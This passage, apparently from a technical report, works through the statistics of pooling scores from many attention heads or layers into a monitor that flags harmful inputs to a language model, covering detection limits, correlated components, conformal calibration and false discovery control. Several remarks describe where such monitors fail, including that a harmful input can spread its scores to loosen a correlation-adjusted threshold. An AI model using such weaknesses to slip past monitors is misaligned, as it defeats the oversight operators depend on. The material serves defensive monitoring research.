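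The maximum uses only the level q = 1, so its boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β above 1/2. This is the best possible boundary when β is at least 3/4, but it is higher than necessary for less sparse signals. If 16 of 1,024 heads carry the signal, the maximum's boundary is a shift of 1.37, while the best possible is 1.18. If 4 heads carry it, both boundaries are 2.06.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) point out in *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* that when a signal falls between the two boundaries, the highest-scoring component is usually a clean one. An operator who investigated an alarm in this range by inspecting the top few heads would probably inspect the wrong ones.

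Rules based on the false discovery rate, including Simes's rule, do no better than the maximum. Donoho and Jin prove that they have exactly the maximum's detection boundary, and Kipnis extends the result to p-values from many other models, including Poisson counts. These rules fall short because they use the ratio of the number of high scores to the number expected by chance. In the million-component example, about 300 components score above 3.5, when 233 would be expected. That excess is very significant, but the ratio is only 1.3, and Simes's rule needs a ratio of 100 at a 1% false-alarm rate.

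Donoho and Jin prove that Fisher's rule cannot separate harmful from clean inputs when β is above 1/2 and the shift is at most √(2 log m). Each of the m^(1−β) shifted components adds at most an amount of order log m to Fisher's sum, whose noise is about 2√m, so the signal shrinks relative to the noise as m grows. Stouffer's rule fails for the same reason. At β = 1/2 exactly, Fisher's rule can still do well. In the million-component example, it detects about 81% of the harmful inputs, against 37% for Stouffer's rule.

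The comparison between higher criticism and the maximum depends partly on the assumption that every affected component shifts by the same amount, which seems unlikely for attention heads. Kipnis allows the affected scores to have a variance σ² different from 1. The maximum is then weaker than higher criticism only for β between 1/2 and 1 − σ²/4, a range that disappears when σ² reaches 2. Arias-Castro and colleagues find that the maximum matches higher criticism for every β above 1/2 when each affected component's shift is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. Uneven signals help the maximum because they produce a few large scores.

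The other assumption is that clean scores are normal. Heavier tails favour higher criticism. Donoho and Jin work out the case of the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, and find that higher criticism has a lower detection boundary than the maximum at every level of sparsity. When 16 of 1,024 heads carry the signal, their formulas put the boundary at a shift of 0.98 standard deviations for higher criticism and 2.94 for the maximum. With 4 heads, the boundaries are 2.94 and 3.92.

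The heavy-tailed rules, such as the Cauchy combination, appear to perform much like the maximum here. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* compares a Pareto-based rule with the maximum on 50,000 components. The Pareto rule was marginally better when the scores had Laplace tails and the signal was dense, and indistinguishable from the maximum when the scores had Cauchy tails. The paper does not derive the Pareto rule's boundary.

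### Diffuse signals

When β is below 1/2, more than √m components carry the signal, and sums work well. The signal raises Stouffer's pooled score by m^(1−β)·μ/√m, so the score can detect shifts much larger than m^(β−1/2). According to Kou and Walther (2019), in *Large-Scale inference with block structure*, no rule can detect shifts much smaller than this threshold. The threshold goes to zero as m grows, so a monitor that reads more of the network can detect fainter signals, provided that they reach a large enough share of the components.

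This assumes that all the shifts go in the suspicious direction. Arias-Castro and colleagues study shifts of size μ that may go in either direction and so may cancel in Stouffer's sum. They prove that the sum of the squared scores, Σzᵢ², is essentially optimal for β up to 1/2. This sum detects the signal when μ²·m^(1−β)/√m is large, and every test fails when that quantity goes to zero.

A diffuse signal is harder to detect when the direction of each head's shift is unknown. Suppose 256 of 1,024 heads carry the signal and the false-alarm rate is 1%. If all 256 shift up, Stouffer's rule detects half of such inputs at a shift of 0.29 per head. If some shift up and others down, the sum of squares detects half at a shift of 0.65. Attacks can move heads in both directions, so an operator with labelled attacks should first use them to learn each head's direction.

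As the number of components grows, higher criticism becomes optimal for diffuse signals as well as sparse ones. Kou and Walther credit this result to earlier work, and Cai, Jeng and Jin cover both cases in *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures*. The result doesn't justify using higher criticism on every monitor, because on the 100-component monitor higher criticism missed almost all of the diffuse cases.

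### How far 1,024 heads are from the limit

The boundaries describe what happens as m goes to infinity, and m = 1,024 is far too small for them to predict detection rates. With 16 heads shifted by 1.18, exactly on the boundary, and a 1% false-alarm rate, the maximum detects 3% of harmful inputs, Stouffer's rule 4% and Fisher's rule 6%. The variance of the likelihood ratio limits any test to about 12% here, even a test given the number of affected heads and the size of the shift. Raising the shift to 1.37, the maximum's own boundary, increases the maximum's detection rate to only 4%.

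Convergence can be very slow. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected excess at the best level for β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, a signal above the boundary. It was 1.6 standard deviations with a million components and 2.3 with ten billion, still less than the 2.5 that the limiting formula gives for clean inputs.

With 1,000 components, the limiting formula for higher criticism, √(2 log log m), gives a threshold of about 2, which is far too low. In Donoho and Jin's 2015 simulations, the threshold was 10.1 for a 1% false-alarm rate and 30.3 for 0.1%. For the variant that skips p-values of 1/m or less, the thresholds were only 4.0 and 5.0. An operator who uses higher criticism should set the threshold by simulation or, better, from held-out clean inputs.

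The Berk–Jones test avoids much of this trouble. In its one-sided form, it computes for each k the probability that the k-th smallest of m clean p-values would be as low as the observed one, and takes the smallest of these probabilities, so a single low p-value doesn't get too much weight. The test has the same optimal boundary as higher criticism, and Kou and Walther say it appears to perform better at realistic sizes.

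The table gives the shift at which each of the simpler rules detects half of the harmful inputs, with 1,024 independent heads and a 1% false-alarm rate. The last column gives the theoretical boundary. For 64 and 256 heads, the theory determines only how the boundary scales with m, so those two figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Heads with the signal | β | Stouffer | Fisher | Maximum | Boundary for large m |
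|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.13 |

The theory correctly predicts that the maximum is best when 4 heads carry the signal and that sums are best when 256 do. But Fisher's rule does much better than its theorem suggests. At 16 heads, where it is powerless in the limit, it performs about as well as the maximum, and at 64 heads it is the best of the three. Fisher's rule is a reasonable choice for a monitor of this size unless only a few heads carry the signal.

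Arias-Castro and colleagues ran simulations with 10,000 and 100,000 variables. The sum of squares beat the maximum once √m variables carried the signal, and higher criticism stayed competitive at every level of sparsity. They scored each rule by the lowest sum of its false-alarm and missed-detection rates at any threshold. The threshold with the lowest sum can produce far more false alarms than an operator would accept, so these scores leave out most of the harm from higher criticism's heavy tail.

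These figures also assume that the affected components are scattered at random. If they are next to each other, a monitor can detect much weaker signals by averaging over runs of neighbours. Suppose the 16 affected components form one unbroken run among 1,024. A rule that averages every run of 16 and takes the largest average detects half of the harmful inputs at a shift of about 1.07, compared with 2.5 for the plain maximum. Kou and Walther build a version of higher criticism that tries runs of many lengths, and prove that it remains optimal when the affected components do not form runs. Heads within a layer have no natural order, but layers do, and a signal that enters the residual stream tends to persist in the layers that follow. But the noise persists too, which makes averaging over neighbouring layers less effective than in this example.

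### Splitting the false-alarm budget

An operator who does not know whether to expect a sparse or a diffuse signal can run a rule for each and raise the alarm if either one fires. If each rule has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the overall rate is at most 1%, because it cannot exceed the sum of the two rates, however the rules' scores are related.

Running both rules on the 100-component monitor, each at half the false-alarm rate, raises Stouffer's threshold from 2.326 to 2.576 and the maximum's from 3.719 to 3.891. The pair detects at least 66% of the diffuse cases, compared with 75% for Stouffer's rule alone, and at least 87% of the sparse cases, compared with 90% for the maximum alone. These losses are small next to those from using either rule alone on the other's kind of signal, where it detects only 3% of cases. The normal distribution's tails are so thin that halving the false-alarm rate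 raises each threshold only slightly.

Owen gives a further argument for the split. A rule is admissible if no other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects every signal at least as well and some signals better. If each of several rules is admissible, the combined rule is too. Both Stouffer's rule and the maximum are admissible for normal scores, so the pair is as well. An operator can find a rule with the same false-alarm rate that detects some signals better than the pair does, but it will detect others worse.

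The pair is weaker against signals of intermediate sparsity. When 10 of the 100 components shift by 2, it detects between 28% and 54% of harmful inputs, while Fisher's rule alone detects 72%. Adding Fisher's rule and giving each of the three rules a third of the budget removes most of this weakness. The trio detects at least 61% of the diffuse cases, 84% of the sparse ones and 59% of the intermediate ones. For an operator with no labelled examples, the trio seems a better choice than any single rule in the example.

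Statisticians have reached similar solutions for regression when testing whether any of many variables affects an outcome. *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025) proves that a sum and a maximum become independent as the number of variables grows, so their false alarms rarely coincide. It combines their p-values with the Cauchy formula and cites earlier work in which this had more power than taking the smaller p-value. In simulations for *Adaptive Test for High Dimensional Quantile Regression*, a 2025 paper on the same approach, the sum was best for dense signals and the maximum for extremely sparse ones, while the Cauchy combination did well throughout.

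Other tests cover the range between sparse and diffuse signals. *Adaptive Test Procedure for High Dimensional Regression Coefficient* (2026) adds up the k largest scores for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then combines the resulting p-values. The omnibus test of Futschik and colleagues does much the same for every k. *Global Testing of Gaussian Means by Combining Marginal and Conditional Evidence* (2026) cites a recent test that combines a sum of squares, a maximum and higher criticism.

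Each of these combinations has the intended false-alarm rate only if its input p-values are valid. The textbook thresholds for Stouffer's and Fisher's rules guarantee that rate only when the components are also independent.

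## Theory: correlated components and the true false-alarm rate

The layers of a transformer cannot be independent, because each adds its output to the same residual stream, which still contains what earlier layers added. A crude model shows roughly how strong the correlation is. Suppose a detector reads one number from the stream after each layer, and each layer adds an independent random amount with the same variance to that number. After layer l, the number is a sum of l terms, and the first k of them make up the number after an earlier layer k. The correlation between the two numbers is therefore √(k/l), which is 0.98 for layers 20 and 21 and 0.58 for layers 10 and 30. The average over all pairs of layers in a 32-layer model is 0.67.

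Attention heads do not accumulate in this way, but they all process the same input, so a very long prompt or one in a rare language may raise many of their scores at once. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) describes the p-values computed from one image classifier as "highly dependent" for this reason.

### What correlation does to a sum

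Take the monitor with 100 components again, and let every pair of clean scores have the same correlation ρ. One way to produce such scores is

zᵢ = √ρ · V + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

where V is a standard normal variable that all components share and εᵢ is component i's own noise. Each score still has variance 1, so nothing looks wrong when an operator examines one component at a time. But the variance of Stouffer's S now includes a covariance of ρ for every pair:

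Var(S) = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 100 and an illustrative ρ = 0.3, the variance is 30.7 instead of 1. The standard deviation is then 5.54, so the textbook threshold of 2.326 is only 0.42 standard deviations above the mean, and an alarm meant to go off on 1% of clean inputs goes off on about 34%.

The mean of these 100 scores is as variable as the mean of 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent scores. Adding more components hardly helps, because the effective number of independent scores cannot exceed 1/ρ. For the 32 layers of the crude model, the effective number is about 1.5.

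Even weak correlations can raise the false-alarm rate substantially when many components are summed, because the effect depends on roughly m times ρ. At ρ = 0.01, the nominal 1% alarm goes off on 5% of clean inputs with 100 components and on 24% with 1,024. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example from a related problem, pooling p-values across many inputs instead of many components. Ranking all the inputs against the same n clean scores gives any two p-values a correlation of only 1/(n + 2). Yet if Fisher's rule pools 3n of them at a nominal 5%, the true false-alarm rate approaches 20.5% as n grows.

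An operator who knows the correlation can restore the 1% false-alarm rate by raising Stouffer's threshold to 2.326 × 5.54 = 12.9, but the detection rate for the diffuse signal then falls from 75% to 4%. The signal, a shift of 0.3 in every component, still moves S by 3, but that is now only about half a standard deviation. No other rule can do better on this signal, because Stouffer's sum remains the most powerful test when all pairs have the same correlation and all components shift equally. Detecting half of such inputs now requires a shift of 1.29 per component, compared with 0.23 under independence. A monitor's ability to detect ever fainter diffuse signals by reading more of the network therefore depends on the components being independent.

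Correlation does much less harm when the signal is a spike in a single component. Bonferroni's threshold of 3.719 keeps the false-alarm rate within its target under any dependence, and at ρ = 0.3 the true rate is about 0.9%. The maximum still detects 90% of spikes of size 5. The correlation can even help if the operator first subtracts each input's average score from all its components. This removes nearly all of the shared variation and leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.83, so after rescaling the spike is almost six standard deviations high and the detection rate is about 99%. The subtraction also removes any signal that shifts all components equally. Real components have uneven correlations, so the equivalent step requires an estimate of the whole covariance matrix, which has over half a million distinct entries for 1,024 heads.

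### Correcting Fisher's rule

Correlation leaves the mean of Fisher's sum at 2m and changes its spread. Morton Brown's correction of 1975 replaces the textbook chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one that has the right mean and variance. The variance requires the covariance between each pair of terms −2 ln pᵢ. For normal scores with correlation ρ, James Kost and Michael McDermott approximated this in 2002 as

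3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³

At ρ = 0.3, the covariance is 1.04. The variance of the sum for 100 components is 100 × 4 + 9,900 × 1.04, or about 10,700, compared with 400 under independence. The matching distribution is 26.8 times a chi-squared variable with about 7.5 degrees of freedom, instead of the 200 degrees of freedom under independence. This raises the 1% threshold from 249.4 to about 516. Without the correction, the alarm goes off on about 27% of clean inputs.

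The corrected rule detects about 4% of the diffuse cases and between 1% and 2% of the sparse ones. It depends on the correlations being correct, and matching two moments doesn't guarantee accuracy in the far tail, where a strict threshold lies. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, exclude both corrections because they produce only approximate p-values.

### Thresholds that hold under any dependence

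Vovk and Wang look for ways to combine p-values without knowing how the components depend on one another. The simplest is to double the average p-value, which gives a valid p-value under any dependence. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the alarm goes off when the average is at most 0.005.

To prove the bound, let a be the share of clean inputs whose average p-value is at most t. Over any share a of the clean inputs, each component's p-values average at least a/2, with equality only if these inputs have that component's lowest p-values. The average across all components is therefore also at least a/2. For the inputs we chose, that average is at most t, so a is at most 2t.

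The factor of 2 cannot be smaller in general. Suppose two components have p-values that add up to 0.02 on 2% of clean inputs, such as 0.003 and 0.017, and are equal on the rest. Each p-value can still be evenly spread between 0 and 1, but their average is 0.01 on 2% of clean inputs, twice as often as a valid p-value would be that low. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the factor cannot be smaller even if the order of the components is known not to affect their joint distribution, as long as the rule treats all the p-values alike.

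Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, pool the layers of image classifiers using twice the average p-value, because they expect strong dependence between layers. This rule makes a safety alarm very insensitive. With 100 components, a single clean-looking p-value of 0.5 brings the sum to the limit for raising an alarm, so the rule has practically no chance of detecting a lone spike. At ρ = 0.3, every component has to shift by about 3.4 for the rule to detect half of harmful inputs, compared with 1.29 for Stouffer's sum with the corrected threshold.

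The geometric mean, which is Fisher's rule in another form, must be multiplied by e (about 2.72). That puts the threshold for Fisher's sum at about 1,121, more than double the threshold needed for a correlation of 0.3. In Vovk and Wang's simulations, the arithmetic and geometric means did well when the tests were very similar, and Bonferroni did best when they were almost independent.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, define the "price for validity" as the factor by which a rule's threshold must shrink to stay valid under any dependence between the p-values. For 100 p-values at the 1% level, relative to the threshold for independent tests, this factor is 1.005 for Bonferroni, 5.2 for Simes, 7.5 for the Cauchy rule and 78 for the geometric mean. Relative to the threshold for identical p-values, it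 is 100 for Bonferroni and 2.7 for the geometric mean, but unchanged for Simes and Cauchy. Chen and colleagues prove that, within two broad families of rules, only Simes and Cauchy have the same threshold for independent tests as for identical ones.

### The Cauchy rule at ordinary thresholds

The threshold is right at both extremes but may be wrong in between. Liu and Xie's guarantee for correlated normal scores applies in the limit as the allowed false-alarm rate goes to zero, but operators use fixed rates such as 1%. Ota (2026) examines this gap in *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test*, using the same model of one shared factor. When V is high, many components have moderately low p-values at once, and their Cauchy terms together shift the pooled score. This shift is negligible relative to an extremely high threshold, but not relative to an ordinary one.

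Ota proves that the textbook threshold becomes exact as the number of components m grows only if the correlation ρ shrinks fast enough that ρ(log m)³ goes to zero. For 1,024 heads, (log m)³ is 333, so the correlation would have to be well below 0.003. With ρ fixed at 0.3 and very many components, Ota's limit implies that an alarm with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% has a true rate of about 3%. In Ota's simulations at a nominal 5%, the true rate exceeded 15% with 20,000 components and a correlation of about 0.1. These errors are much smaller than Stouffer's, but a team that reviews alarms by hand would notice getting three times as many false alarms as expected.

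Ota's repair keeps the pooled score and raises the threshold according to the estimated correlation. In the same simulations, it kept the false-alarm rate below about 7.5%. The estimate comes from the input itself, since a strong shared factor makes a single input's scores unusually close together. A harmful input can spread its scores out, which lowers the estimate and moves the threshold back toward the textbook value.

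The problem may not appear with fewer p-values. *MATCH* (2026) combined 20 dependent p-values in simulations. It reports false-alarm rates near the intended level for every rule tested, and the highest power for the Cauchy rule. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives explicit limits on the number of tests and the strength of their correlation.

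The Cauchy rule's advantage over Bonferroni depends on whether extreme scores occur together. Gui, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* that, at very strict thresholds, a truncated Cauchy rule is more powerful than Bonferroni only if extreme scores occur together and the signal is not extremely sparse. Normal scores fail the first condition unless two of them are perfectly correlated, because at any weaker correlation sufficiently extreme values almost never coincide. Ota adds that the Cauchy rule has the same detection boundary as the maximum for sparse signals.

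Residual-stream scores may be a better case for it. Gui and colleagues give the example of overlapping gene sets, each with a p-value pooled from its members. When one set's p-value is extreme, the chance that another's is equally extreme tends to the number of shared genes divided by the size of the larger set. The stream after layer 20 contains everything the first 10 layers wrote, so the scores after layers 10 and 20 could behave like those of a smaller gene set and a larger one that contains it.

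### E-values

An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 on clean inputs. An alarm that fires when the score reaches 100 has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, because the average would exceed 1 if more than 1% of clean inputs scored that high. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) explains that, for arbitrarily dependent e-values, the only valid merging rules that no other valid rule improves on are weighted averages, which may put some weight on the constant 1.

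For a normal score zᵢ and an expected spike of size μ, exp(μzᵢ − μ²/2) is an e-value. With 100 components and μ = 5, a single component needs an e-value of 10,000, or a score of 4.34, to bring the average to 100 by itself. The rule therefore detects about 75% of spikes of size 5, compared with 90% for Bonferroni, and it almost never detects a diffuse signal.

Multiplying e-values accumulates weak evidence much faster, but it requires the components to be independent or nearly so. With μ = 0.3 and independent components, the product detects 49% of the diffuse cases. If the correlation between components is 0.3, the same alarm goes off on 29% of clean inputs.

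*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) recommends averaging e-values as the default way to combine results from one dataset, and also treats the average as an ordinary statistic whose threshold is set by simulation. Setting the threshold by simulation suits a monitor better. With μ = 5, the average is the same pooled score that is optimal for a lone spike among independent components. It does worse than Bonferroni mostly because the threshold is set at 100, when a much lower one would give a 1% false-alarm rate.

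The table compares the remedies on the 100-component monitor at ρ = 0.3. Each remedy has a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, though for Fisher's method this bound is approximate.

| Rule | Alarm | One component shifted by 5 | All 100 shifted by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stouffer, corrected for ρ | S above 12.9 | 1% | 4% |
| Fisher, corrected for ρ | sum above 516 | 1–2% | 4% |
| Twice the average p-value | average at most 0.005 | about 0 | about 0 |
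| Average e-value, μ = 5 | at least 100 | 75% | under 1% |
| Maximum, Bonferroni | above 3.719 | 90% | 2% |
| Maximum after subtracting the input's average | above 3.719 after rescaling | 99% | 1% |

### Calibrating the pooled score

A monitor's operator has a large supply of clean inputs, which the statisticians who designed these rules often lacked. The operator can run the whole monitor, including the pooling rule, on these inputs and set the threshold so that 1% of the pooled scores exceed it. Those scores already reflect any correlations between components, so the operator doesn't need to model them.

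Haroush and colleagues use the network's training images to convert channel and layer scores into p-values, then rank the final pooled score among those of separate validation images. The validation images must be separate because the network has adapted to its training images, so its activations on them may differ from those on new images. Errors in the earlier conversions can cause missed detections, but they do not affect the false-alarm guarantee, which depends only on the final ranking.

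Ranking a new pooled score among the scores of n held-out clean inputs, the calibration set, gives a conformal p-value, just as it does for a single component. If the new input is clean and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, apart from ties, so the probability that p is at most 0.01 is at most 1%. Inputs are exchangeable if shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution, as with independent draws from the same traffic. The operator has to fix the components, weights and pooling rule before looking at the calibration set. Choosing the rule that raises the fewest alarms on that set would treat its inputs differently from new ones and break the exchangeability.

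Calibrating after pooling also needs far less data than calibrating each component. A conformal p-value cannot be below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean examples, so for a 1% false-alarm rate Bonferroni's rule needs 9,999 clean examples with 100 components and about 102,400 with 1,024 heads. If the operator instead ranks each input's largest standardised score, 99 examples are enough to reach a p-value of 0.01, however many heads the monitor reads.

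The same approach works for several rules at once. An operator who runs Stouffer's, Fisher's and the maximum rule can take the smallest of their three p-values as a pooled score and calibrate it on a further set of clean inputs. This avoids dividing the false-alarm budget by three, which is wasteful when the rules often raise false alarms on the same inputs.

### One calibration set

The conformal guarantee is an average over all calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and a set that happens to contain few high scores produces a low threshold and too many false alarms for as long as it is used. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the true false-alarm rate across calibration sets. For continuous scores, it is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1) times the nominal rate, rounded down. The table applies this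 to a nominal rate of 1%.

| Clean examples | True false-alarm rate for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| 99 | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 0.54% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 0.84% to 1.2% |
| 102,399 | 0.95% to 1.05% |

So 99 clean examples are enough for a valid alarm on average but leave the actual false-alarm rate very uncertain. About 10,000 seems a reasonable minimum for a 1% alarm. The relative uncertainty depends on how many clean examples score above the threshold, so a 0.1% alarm needs ten times as many clean examples in total for the same precision.

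An operator who wants assurance about the false-alarm rate for their particular set of clean examples can use a stricter threshold. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, the operator needs the alarm to go off only at p-values of 0.005 or less with 999 clean examples, or 0.0084 or less with 9,999. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that the assurance covers every possible threshold at once, which is a stricter requirement. With 1,000 clean examples and 90% confidence, this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

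Magesh and colleagues provide this kind of assurance for a rule that ranks each layer's scores separately. They lower Simes's thresholds once to allow for arbitrary dependence and again to allow for an unlucky calibration set, and they calculate how large that set must be. In their experiments on image classifiers, the measured false-alarm rate stayed within the limit in every setting.

The average guarantee and the assurance for a single calibration set can both fail when traffic changes, because they assume that new clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Suppose users start pasting in long documents, and this raises every clean score on the 100-component monitor by half a standard deviation. With ρ = 0.3, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 8% for the corrected Stouffer rule and from 0.9% to about 5% for the maximum. More calibration data from the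 old traffic would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the threshold for that traffic.

Even with stable traffic, the guarantee applies to clean inputs as a whole, not to each kind of input. If 95% of clean traffic is in English, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on English prompts and 10.5% on all others still meets a 1% target. Calibrating separately for each language would fix this imbalance but would require several thousand clean examples per language.

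## Theory: what false discovery rate control promises

A monitor that reads 1,024 heads runs 1,024 tests on each input, and an operator that screens a million inputs runs a million tests, one per input. The operator can control the false discovery rate over either set of tests. Controlling it across the heads for one input is the same as limiting the false-alarm rate, whereas controlling it across many inputs limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

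### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the measure and a way to control it. Suppose a procedure flags R of m tests, and V of the flagged tests have no real signal. The false share is V/R, or 0 if the procedure flags nothing, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this share over many repetitions. To keep it at or below q:

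1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎.
2. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m.
3. Flag the k tests with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

Their example is a trial of heart attack drugs with 15 outcomes. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. With q = 5%, the fourth p-value is below its limit of 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133. The fifth is above its limit of 0.0167, and all the later ones are above theirs, so the procedure flags the first four outcomes. Bonferroni's single limit of 0.0033 flags only the first three and misses the fourth, which was mortality.

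The limits come from estimating what share of the flags are false. If every test with a p-value up to t is flagged, about mt flags will be false in the worst case, where no test has a signal. With k flags in total, the false share is therefore at most about mt/k. The procedure picks the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below q.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure works for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. For normal scores where only high values are suspicious, it is enough that no component without a signal has a negative correlation with any other component. They also gave a version for arbitrary dependence, which replaces q with

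q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The divisor is 5.19 for 100 tests and 7.51 for 1,024.

### Flagging the components of one input

In the first use, the tests are the components of a single input, and the alarm goes off if the procedure flags any of them. That happens exactly when some k satisfies p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m. Multiplying both sides by m/k gives

min over k of m·p₍ₖ₎ / k ≤ q

which is Simes's rule with α = q. Li and colleagues include a Benjamini–Hochberg alarm among the rules they apply to the layers of image classifiers, and it is Simes's rule under another name.

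On a clean input, every flag is false, so the false share of flags is 1 if the alarm goes off and 0 otherwise. The average of that share is the FDR, which on clean inputs therefore equals the false-alarm rate. If an operator sets q to 10% because one false flag in ten sounds tolerable, and the components are independent, the alarm will go off on 10% of clean inputs.

Suppose ten of 100 components have p-values of 0.0008 and the other 90 have p-values above 0.01. The Simes value is 100 × 0.0008/10 = 0.008, so the alarm goes off at the 1% level. The Bonferroni value is 100 × 0.0008 = 0.08, so its alarm does not. Simes's rule can combine several moderate signals, but a moderate signal in this example is still a score that a clean component reaches only once in 1,250 inputs. On fainter signals, the rule behaves much like the maximum.

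The Benjamini–Yekutieli version loses most of this advantage. The ten p-values must be 0.00019 or lower, and the detection rate for a lone spike of size 5 drops from about 90% to 81%. With 100 components, at least six must meet the limit together for this version to raise an alarm that Bonferroni's rule misses. Bonferroni's rule is also valid under any dependence, so it is the better choice for detecting a signal in five components or fewer.

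The correction is rarely necessary for the alarm. Without it, the false-alarm rate can in principle reach 5.19 times the target with 100 components, but Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that achieves this "quite bizarre". They prove that the rate stays within the target for one-sided normal scores with no negative correlations. For the same kind of scores with no positive correlations, Lyu and Wang (2026) prove in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* that a 5% alarm goes off on at most 5.147% of clean inputs, however many components the monitor reads. Attention heads probably have correlations of both signs. For that case, Lyu and Wang prove only that the excess over the target becomes negligible at strict enough levels when the number of components is fixed. An operator can avoid the problem by calibrating the Simes value on held-out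 clean inputs.

### What the list of flagged components is worth

Unlike Fisher's or Stouffer's rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives an investigator a list of components to examine, but the list is less reliable than a small q suggests.

Strong signals loosen the p-value limit for every other component. Suppose 50 of the 100 components carry an unmistakable signal and the other 50 are independent noise. With q = 1%, the FDR is 0.5%. But the 50 real flags raise the limit from 0.0001 to about 0.005, and the chance that the list includes at least one component without a signal is about 23%. This matters much more to someone who plans to study each flagged component than to someone who wants a general picture.

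Another method, closed testing, gives a firmer statement. It applies Simes's rule to every possible group of components to find which groups could consist entirely of noise. In the example with ten p-values of 0.0008, seven of the ten together with the 90 unflagged components have a Simes value of 97 × 0.0008/7 = 0.011, so at the 1% level all 97 could be noise. With eight of the ten, the value is 0.0098, which rules out that all 98 are noise. So at least three of the ten carry a signal, with 99% confidence if Simes's rule is valid for these components, but the method doesn't identify which three. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points out that closed testing and Benjamini–Hochberg report at least one signal on exactly the same inputs.

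Correlation can also push the FDR of the list above q. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that this could not happen with two-sided tests on normal scores. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this conjecture with an argument found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro. In the counterexample, 96% of the tests have no signal, and one shared factor moves their scores in the opposite direction from the rest. When the factor is extreme, the real signals loosen the limit and the noise also becomes more likely to cross it. At q = 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04%.

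Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found worse cases, in which the FDR at q = 1% reaches at least 1.36 times the target for two-sided tests and 1.83 times for one-sided tests. Both papers' constructions mix real signals with noise, so they weaken the guarantee for the list but don't affect the false-alarm rate on clean inputs. Even for the list, a rise from 1% to 1.8% matters little compared with the other problems.

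Later layers in the residual stream inherit signals from earlier ones, so a correct flag can still mislead. The list of flagged layers shows where a detector can read the signal, which may be far from where the network produced it.

Lists of flagged scores are more informative when combined across many inputs. Magesh and colleagues counted how often their detector flagged each score of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The detector often flagged distances computed at layers 2, 3 and 5 for images from three other photo collections, but seldom for pictures of house numbers, for which layer 4 was more useful. False flags hardly affect such counts because they occur at a low, known rate.

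### A detector with a guarantee

Magesh and colleagues' detector is the most careful application of the first use. It computes a conformal p-value for each of K scores and raises the alarm if, for some k, the k-th smallest is at most αk/(CK), where

C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

The sum is the Benjamini–Yekutieli divisor, and the factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most α. The proof assumes that the calibration set is large enough and that calibration inputs and new clean inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

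To meet that last condition with ε = 1 and 90% confidence, the formula requires about 10,600 clean examples for 11 scores and a 10% false-alarm rate, and about 3 million for 100 components and a 1% rate. An operator who calibrates the pooled Simes value instead can get a similar assurance from about 10,000 examples. The experiments used 5,000 images from the classifier's own training set, which does not meet the theorem's conditions, but the measured false-alarm rates stayed within the limit.

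For ResNet34, one of the two network designs tested, the 11 scores were five Mahalanobis distances, five scores based on correlations between channels (Gram scores), and one score computed from the network's output. With CIFAR-10 as the clean data and a 10% false-alarm rate, the combination detected between 97.0% and 98.0% of the images in each of four foreign sets, compared with between 92.3% and 96.0% for the Gram scores summed over the layers. The main benefit of the combination was more consistent detection across kinds of foreign image. On DenseNet, the other design, the output score alone detected 96.9% of one foreign set but 42.4% of another, while the combination of nine scores detected at least 94.5% of every set.

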